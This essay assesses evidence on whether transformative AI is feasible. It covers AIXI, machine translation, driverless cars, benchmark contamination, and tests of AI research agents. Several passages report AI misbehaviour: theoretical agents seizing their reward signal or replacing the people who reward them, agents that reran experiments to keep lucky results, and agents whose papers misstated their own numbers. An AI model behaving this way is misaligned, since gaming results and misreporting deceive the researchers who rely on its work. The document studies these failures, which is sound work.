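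None of these arguments includes a design. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) proposes studying future AI somewhat as Tsiolkovsky studied rockets, by analysing mathematical descriptions of machines that nobody can yet build. Its main example comes from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent.

AIXI considers every computer program that could describe how the universe works. It gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. It uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Given unlimited computing power, this would work in any environment that a program can describe, including chess and chemistry.

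No real computer could do this. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, and there are about 10³⁰ such programs. A computer that checked a billion billion of them each second would need 40,000 years. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accept that AIXI is uncomputable and therefore unsuitable for exploratory engineering, so they turn to finite versions of it. Researchers have used an approximation of AIXI to play Pac-Man and other simple games, but some experts doubt that this approach leads to human-level AI.

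Muehlhauser and Hibbard want to predict how such agents would behave, not to show that anyone can build them. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own reward signal, much as rats in an experiment kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains. Daniel Dewey argued that an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with something that gave rewards more reliably. These results could be useful warnings even if no one builds an AIXI-like agent, provided real systems resemble one in the relevant respects.

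AIXI is much weaker evidence of feasibility than Tsiolkovsky's calculation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that they are stretching Drexler's term, and that their models might not lead to useful designs the way early work on spaceflight did. Drexler's rules exclude any machine that needs a material stronger than those known, and AIXI's need for unlimited computing power is equivalent. AIXI resembles a proof that a rocket with unlimited propellant can reach any speed, but the rocket equation was persuasive because hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit with a mass ratio of about 8 instead of 8 million.

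Nobody has a comparable equation for predicting a level of intelligence from an amount of computing power and data. Scaling laws come closest, but researchers fitted them to experiments instead of deriving them from a theory, and they predict only a model's loss. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution and produce human-level intelligence, but their range covers 13 orders of magnitude, and the estimate assumes that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

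## Demonstrations of AI capability

No theory can yet predict how intelligent a machine will be before someone builds it, so most claims about AI rest on what existing systems do. One of the oldest examples is machine translation, which IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated to reporters in 1954, but programs took about 60 years to overcome an obstacle that a critic described in 1960.

### Translating Russian with 250 words

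On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them to a computer, which printed English translations within seconds. The program translated more than 60 sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines would be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

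Six rules were enough because the team had chosen the words and the sentences. No word had more than two English equivalents, and a rule could pick between them by checking a neighbouring word or ending. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending shows which. Ordinary text has tens of thousands of words, many of which have several meanings and no such clue nearby.

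American agencies spent about $20 million on translation research over the next decade. In 1966 an official committee found that machines still translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. It called the early results on selected sentences "deceptively encouraging", and most of the funding ended.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had been the first full-time researcher in machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible at all. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", written about a boy who had been looking for his toy box and found it. Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Grammar does not reveal this, so a machine would have to know the usual sizes of things, and countless other facts for other sentences. Bar-Hillel said that this amounted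 to giving the machine a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought too fanciful to discuss.

Current language models normally translate his sentence correctly, for example by using the French word for a playpen rather than a writing pen. This success proves little, because the sentence is famous and the models' training text contains many discussions of it. Large collections of less familiar sentences provide better evidence. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out which object is too big. On WinoGrande, a large set of similar puzzles, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 chose correctly 87.5% of the time. People score about 94%, and guessing scores 50%.

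Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world but, like Newcomb, he had ruled out only one method. He wrongly assumed that people would have to write this knowledge out for the machine, whereas language models acquire much of it from ordinary text.

Machine translation still only partly meets his standard of high quality without human editing. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather forecasts with very little correction, but forecasts use few words and many stock phrases. Current models cover far more subjects, but they do worse in languages with little written text, and courts and hospitals still have good reason to have a person check the translations.

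### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called Dostert's kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", and credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the start of a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus repeated his brother Stuart's comparison of this to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming to be on its way to the moon.

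The comparison fits the 1954 translation program well, because each new word would have brought ambiguities that the program's rules could not resolve. The team could have given the same demonstration whether or not general translation was feasible, so by Bayes' rule the demonstration should have changed opinions very little.

Early progress sometimes leads to the goal. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. A program beat him in 1967, and another beat the world champion in 1997, largely by searching possible moves much faster than the early programs had. Assuming that early progress will stop is as much a mistake as assuming that it will continue.

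Dreyfus's warning applies less to current language models than to the 1954 program, because users of current models choose the words and questions, and a single model can translate, write software and answer questions about law. The warning still applies when a demonstration leaves out the hardest part of a task. The best response is to identify what was left out and look for a later demonstration that includes it.

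### From a highway drive to a taxi service

In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They controlled the accelerator and brakes, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would still have to steer for more than 200 of them, and could not predict when.

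DARPA then held races for vehicles with nobody on board. In 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a desert course more than 140 miles long. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. No person could help the vehicles, which removed the main doubt about the 1995 drive. But the organisers had closed the course to ordinary traffic, and it had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

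Waymo, which began as a Google project staffed partly by veterans of these races, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the desert race and 25 years after the drive across the country. In February 2026 Waymo reported that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu runs a similar service in China.

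Rare events explain part of the delay, because a prototype can do well for years without encountering them. They still cause problems. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. Waymo also recalled its software that month because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Only a large service can show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than people driving in the same areas. That is still too few miles to compare death rates. About 1.2 Americans die in road accidents per 100 million miles driven, so cars as dangerous as average drivers would be expected to cause about 1.5 deaths over Waymo's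 distance, and would have about a 22% chance of causing none.

Waymo's taxis have shown that driving without a human driver in the car is technically feasible in selected cities, but not that a car can drive itself wherever a person can. Waymo also employs people who advise the cars remotely, and it does not publish enough about its costs to show whether the service makes money.

### What a benchmark score shows

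A benchmark tests a system on many tasks with a fixed scoring rule. This makes it harder for a developer to report only the successes, but people still have to ask what caused the score. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, recalls in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* (Meaningness) that in early AI papers, researchers typically ran a program on three small inputs and then made claims about the mind. He thinks many later papers make a similar mistake when they report a percentage without testing which features of the system or the task produced it.

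SWE-bench shows how difficult it can be to measure AI capability. It contains 2,294 programming problems that people reported in real software projects, and it checks each solution with the project's own tests. Developers long advertised their models with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these 500 that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited problems, including tests that rejected working programs. OpenAI also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

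These two faults push scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the audited problems were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the tests rejected correct solutions to all of them, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 84%. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, raises scores. A model that can solve half the problems without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to 40% of the rest, would score 70%. A score near 80% could therefore come from an excellent model marked down by flawed tests or from a weaker model that has memorised some of the answers.

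Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, use the audit to argue against the idea that benchmark scores prove general ability. They point out that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro draws partly on private code, but they acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only some of the gap.

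The best score on SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This weakens the argument that the low first scores showed a lasting limit, but it doesn't prove that the models' skill more than tripled. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026, and both faults could affect its scores too. Comparing results on public problems with results on equally hard private ones would help separate skill from memorization.

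Landgrebe and Smith describe a test for contamination in which researchers removed a wrong option from multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. A model could work out the right answer from knowledge of the subject, but it would be unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless the question was in its training data. Some commercial models supplied the missing option correctly.

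Developers can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, researchers found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best version's score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 19 points above the versions' true level on average.

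### One model and two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored below 1% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. A low score can, however, come from poor testing rather than a lack of capability.

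On 3 September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. It also reported a score of 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the information available to the model during a long task. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, so someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the complete system could do.

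Both scores are correct. The one from the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, while the other is closer to what a customer can get from the whole product. One working set-up is enough to show that a task is feasible, so the higher score is the relevant one here. That score still covers only puzzles of this kind, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

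Concluding from a low score that AI cannot do something is risky, because the tester may have used a poor harness, given the system too little time or written a test that rejects good answers. A low score is better evidence of inability after several teams have tried hard to raise it and failed.

### What developers report about AI research

Developers' claims that their systems can do AI research have attracted particular attention because such systems might speed up the development of their successors. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), this is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by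 March 2028.

For each day they worked, OpenAI's researchers used the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Heavy use does not show that the work succeeds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that a person still had to step in more than half the time on jobs of four to eight hours.

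OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. As with METR's time horizon, these lengths are how long a person would take. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models.

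The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and software writing, the success rate would be 52%. With 80% monitoring and 20% software writing, it would be 68% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would make the rate understate their progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI warned about such changes in the mix of tasks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

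OpenAI's staff also said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, although one specialist credited an agent with suggesting important ones. This is fairly strong evidence that agents were not yet supplying most of these ideas, because the company had little reason to understate its own product. Reports of what AI contributes to research usually overstate it, and METR (2026) warns that they are biased towards successes.

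Agents have done well on tasks where people can define success as a number. A language model can often answer a hard question more accurately if it tries many solutions and picks the most common answer, but this uses a lot of computing power. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes how an agent wrote and revised rules for deciding which attempts to continue. Its best rules matched the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers while generating about 70% less text, and the search for rules cost about $40. People had chosen the problem and built the environment that scored the agent's attempts.

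Developers have also sent AI-written papers to human reviewers. ČT24's *AI poprvé napsala vědeckou studii, která prošla recenzním řízením* (2026), a Czech news report, describes three papers by The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. One scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop of a 2025 machine-learning conference, and the developers then withdrew it as planned.

Passing peer review once is weak evidence of reliable research. When a major conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three poor papers is accepted is 49%. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but a less open developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances.

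### What outside tests found

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors, who already knew the subject, then graded the agent's papers.

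The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the authors' own. However, the agents dropped the ambitious ones within hours, after small, weak experiments, and never started over. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

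The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults that the experts later found, so lack of feedback was not the main problem. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some leading members of their team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. But they had recorded the team's expectations beforehand, and the results did not confirm all of them. Nine of 11 respondents had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, and the agents did not. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same way, so the first harness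 probably did not cause the failure.

Later tests used newer models and more problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because the paper did not match its code or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

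The agents may be closer to the goal than their complete lack of successes suggests. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the detailed requirements for the scientific work, but one unmet requirement was enough to fail a paper. A moderate improvement could therefore produce many successes, just as slightly better accuracy at each step can make a long task possible. Some failures also concerned record-keeping, such as a missing plan file, but 83 of the papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

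| Agent | Papers passing the honesty check, of 15 | Requirements for the scientific work met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |

The newer models did much better than Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. This comparison is uncertain, partly because GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, including its own. If it favoured its own work, the true gap between the models is smaller, but the main finding is stronger, because no paper passed even with lenient grading.

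Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to find a new training method, then compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had not seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the human method's improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of it, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by adapting older methods.

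Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping lucky ones. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps partly because they had told the main agent to check its helpers' work. It caught five false or misleading results. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the published method in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None matched the original, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

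Studies with AI judges have produced more favourable results. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), another Russian report, describes nearly 1,000 agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. Two AI judges gave a sample of these studies 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for comparable human papers, but rated the human papers higher for novelty and importance. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and AI reviewers placed the papers below main-conference level and gave them low marks for novelty.

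The high marks for rigour deserve little weight until experts have checked a random sample. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that AI judges favour long answers and are swayed by citations and formatting. One of the AI reviewers used by Kirgis and colleagues recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most benchmarks for research agents reward finishing a task or answering correctly, and only a minority test whether the research is sound.

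*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) presents a more optimistic view. It describes groups of agents working on theoretical topics and concludes that agents can already do much of the ordinary research in such fields. It also reports that the agents produced results faster than anyone could assess them, and that too little had been reviewed to know how much was correct. The claim is plausible for mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, but a computer cannot check so easily whether an experiment was worth doing.

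### Which claims the evidence supports

The table separates claims that people often combine. "Demonstrated" means that a working system has done the task under the stated conditions.

| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programs can use knowledge of the world to translate ambiguous sentences | Demonstrated |
| Programs can translate any text to a professional standard without checks | Not demonstrated |
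| Cars can carry paying passengers in selected cities with no driver on board | Demonstrated |
| Cars can drive themselves anywhere that people can | Not demonstrated |
| Agents can run AI experiments and improve a method against a fixed score | Demonstrated, but unreliable for some kinds of work |
| Agents can reliably turn an open experimental question into research that experts accept | Not demonstrated |
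| AI can develop better AI without people | Not demonstrated |

Whether anyone has demonstrated AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under definitions based on performance, but not under those that require a human-like range of abilities or efficient learning of new skills. There was too little evidence about AI replacing workers to judge the claim under economic definitions.

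Some of that evidence is out of date, including a top score of 24% on an earlier ARC benchmark, well below GPT-6 Astra's score on the newer one. Astra's result weakens the case against AGI under a definition based on learning new tasks, but it is little evidence of whether a system could do most jobs. Under the definition used here, matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the failures at open-ended research are enough to show that nobody had demonstrated AGI with the systems tested.

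## How philosophers and forecasters judge claims about transformative AI

When nobody has built a technology, people often disagree about the burden of proof, which is the question of which side must supply evidence, and how much, before others accept its claim. Someone who expects transformative AI may ask doubters to prove that it will not arrive, while a doubter may answer that people who make extraordinary forecasts should justify them. The Patent Office could require Joseph Newman to prove that his energy machine worked, but nobody has the authority to assign the burden of proof for claims about AI.

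### An "if" that becomes a "then"

Philosophers had this argument about nanotechnology before they had it about AI. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann criticised a pattern he found in much writing about future technology. A writer starts with a condition, such as "if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years", then turns to something that needs attention now, such as preparing the economy for worldwide abundance. This leads readers to plan for an event that the writer introduced only as a possibility.

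Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. It is fair to say that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He thinks some advocates drop the condition and claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely it is to succeed. This worries him partly because people have limited attention for ethical problems, and remote ones can crowd out urgent ones. He also objects that many promises about nanotechnology rest on the assumption that engineers can build anything the laws of nature allow, which confuses physical possibility with technical feasibility.

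An extrapolation can also make readers forget the "if". Nordmann quoted the minutes of a workshop on devices that connect brains to computers, which said that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, so at a similar rate they might match natural speech by 2020. He replied that no existing trend led from spelling out words by concentrating to anything like speech. The forecast missed its date, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about 40 to 50% of normal conversational speed. These implants detected the brain's signals for moving the mouth, not thoughts. Nordmann was right to distrust the trend, but the goal was less remote than he suggested.

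Nordmann accuses Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI is impossible or thousands of years away seems "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and that people should therefore consider the possibility that it will arrive within 50 years. Nordmann compares this to creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution with certainty. He points out that people who wanted action on global warming first had to produce evidence that the threat was real.

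Nordmann is right that we cannot infer from uncertainty alone whether a probability is 50% or one in a billion. But he also reads Bostrom as saying that human-level AI is as likely as not by 2050, and Bostrom does not say that in the passage. Bostrom claims, correctly, that a picture of 2050 without human-level AI also rests on an assumption. Anyone who plans for 2050 has to give human-level AI some probability, and a probability of zero needs support as much as any other.

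### When a mere possibility counts

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that some very unlikely events would be so bad that it is still best to prepare for them. One of her examples was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, would destroy the Earth. She thought ethicists should choose their subjects by how much good the work would do, not by how speculative the subjects are.

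The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to say which possibilities deserve this treatment. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) defines a "mere possibility argument" as one that draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action might have a certain result. Such an argument can be good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, it is enough to tell him that it might be loaded, because he loses nothing by putting it down.

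The trouble is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could failing to act. Hansson therefore proposes two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Could the technology just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much?
- **Alternative causes.** Would the result be just as plausible without the technology?

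He applies the second test to the worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, so the worry is not a reason to single out nanotechnology. The same reply works against a bare claim that AI could increase inequality. It works less well against the claim that machines more capable than people could escape human control, because few other technologies could create that danger. The first test still applies to that claim, since such machines might also prevent pandemics or wars.

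Hansson answers Roache's collider example in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020). Particles from space have always struck the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider produces, so physicists had a specific reason to dismiss the fear. He also discusses polywater, a supposed form of water. In 1969, some people feared it would convert all the natural water on the planet into polywater. Chemists had good reasons to doubt that it had the properties claimed for it, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. Nobody has an equally strong reason to dismiss human-level AI, and the human brain is a reason to think it physically possible.

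In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) combines the two tests into a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions and check them against science. After applying the tests, they ask whether the effect would be new, unlimited in space and time, or disruptive to complex systems. Finally, they look for a decision they could still defend afterwards. Transformative AI would probably rank as serious on all three counts. People can use the procedure to choose which possibilities to study, but they still need a probability to decide how much to spend on them.

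The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology if the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge they rely on, but he would not call it applied ethics.

### Believing and preparing

Nordmann and Roache disagree less than they seem to, because believing that a technology will arrive and preparing for it require different amounts of evidence. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of H, the earlier rule for acting on a claim with probability P becomes

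P > C/H

A hypothetical $100 million programme that would prevent $50 billion of harm if a technology arrived is worthwhile when the chance of arrival is above 0.2%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should therefore support the programme, even though they think the technology will almost certainly not arrive. Fermi and Szilard may similarly have disagreed about whether to prepare for a chain reaction rather than about how likely it was.

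The formula is incomplete without Nordmann's point about scarce attention, because the same $100 million might do more good elsewhere. It also gives absurd results if people can choose any value for H, because a large enough imagined disaster, however improbable, would justify any expense. Someone therefore has to screen the possibilities first, as Hansson proposes.

Preparations can also outlast the reason for them. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of the supply. Laboratories later learned to test blood for HIV, so only a short waiting period was needed to cover infections too recent to detect. Hansson reported in 2020 that many countries still had the lifetime ban. A government that prepares for transformative AI should therefore decide in advance what evidence would lead it to end its preparations.

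### Current systems and thought experiments

In a series of essays in 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguished two ways of thinking about future AI. People who take what he calls the engineering approach begin with existing systems and ask which of their problems will grow. People who take the philosophy approach imagine very advanced systems and reason about how they would behave. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser comes from the second approach. It is an imaginary AI that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Steinhardt was writing about safety, but the same division affects judgements of feasibility.

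He began as an engineer in this sense, but he argues that engineers' own evidence supports paying attention to thought experiments. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* describes cases in which more of the same thing produced a new kind of behaviour. For example, researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became the dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s, once computers could store enough data. Anyone who judged machine learning by the computers of 1960 would therefore have underestimated it.

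Most predictions about AI start from current systems or from human beings. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, suggests adding thought experiments as a third starting point, because each starting point misleads in its own way. He thinks most researchers would give about 95% of the weight to experience and 5% to philosophy, and he favours a split closer to even.

One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering. This is a good objection to giving engineering evidence and thought experiments equal weight when the question is feasibility. Thought experiments can suggest abilities and dangers that nobody has measured, but they do not show whether or when anyone can build the machine they describe. Steinhardt himself thinks we can learn a surprising amount about later systems from experiments on current ones.

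### Multiplying ten steps

Another way to judge a large claim is to divide it into smaller ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this. It was written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require machines in large-scale use that do the equivalent of one person's work for under $25 an hour, so the claim they assessed is about practical feasibility by a set date.

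"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that would have to happen by then and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. The last column gives the product of these estimates.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
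| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

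They chose the smallest figure, 16%, by comparing computers with brains. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that current hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100 times in 15 years, so AGI would have to run on about 1,000 times less computation than a brain uses. They were 80% sure that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than a brain. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the chance that AGI needs at least 1,000 times less is about 17%, close to their 16%.

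The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Simulating every neuron with the electrically realistic model used by Shulman and Bostrom takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. If that figure replaces the original estimate, the same calculation gives about 56% for the third step and 1.4% for the whole list. Smaller computing needs would also make it easier to produce enough chips. If that raised the fifth step from 46% to 80%, the total would be 2.4%.

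Multiplying the probabilities is valid even when the steps are correlated, as long as each estimate takes the earlier successes into account, which is hard to do. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that we live in an easy world, where each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that we live in a hard world, where each succeeds with probability 0.4. Before any step has happened, each has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.1%. The true chance that all ten succeed is 7%, almost entirely because of the easy world. After five successes we would probably be in an easy world, and the sixth step should be given an 87% chance.

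Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They raised their estimates for chips and power on the assumption that the world was on its way to AGI, and lowered those for avoiding war and regulation because governments might react badly. These adjustments are reasonable, but they may still have been too small for the technical steps, because researchers who had solved the first two would have AI that could help with the others, especially robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected some help with robots but doubted that AI would speed up hardware much, since chips were already approaching physical limits.

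The list also leaves out alternative routes. An AI that learned a job as slowly as a person would still be useful if its owner could then copy it a million times, so the second step may not be necessary. If there were a 50% chance of a way round each of the first five steps when it failed, their probabilities would rise to 80%, 70%, 58%, 80% and 73%, and the total would be about 7%. The authors deny neglecting parallel paths and say they kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI. This defence works better for the steps about chips and cost than for the one about learning.

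"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always produce a low number. Even ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. The method is most useful for finding which estimates most affect the result. Removing all five possible derailments would raise the paper's estimate from 0.4% to only 1.1%, while making the cost target certain would raise it to 2.5%. The 0.4% estimate seems too low, but a good argument for a much higher one would have to show which steps are unnecessary or easier than the paper assumes.

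"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, puts the probability at 0.4%. Both agree that AGI is possible and likely eventually, and Sanders was working at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Their definition of transformative AGI excludes a machine that does all office work brilliantly at $1,000 an hour, so it would be a mistake to quote the 0.4% as the chance of human-level AI by 2043.

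### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity, for example, because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. Where a mistake could kill someone, as in medicine, organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly even when a model performs well in tests.

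Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. Even if they are right that change will take decades, AI could still be transformative, because the industrial revolution also took decades. Their argument is mainly about practical feasibility and dates, and gives less reason to doubt that people can build a human-level system.

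The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that people had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their employers to reorganise anything. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up AI research. Only a few companies would have to adopt AI for that to happen, so slow adoption in hospitals and factories would not prevent it.

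Members of the two groups later published a list of points they agree on. They accept that AI will remain a normal technology until something like a strong form of AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies deployed it in the next few years. They still disagree about whether that will happen soon. Every AI agent failed the research test by Lee and colleagues, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the best agent came close enough to passing that this support may not last.

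### Twenty-two forecasters

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree strongly work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found large disagreements about AI in a 2022 forecasting tournament and ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people. The "concerned" participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting events.

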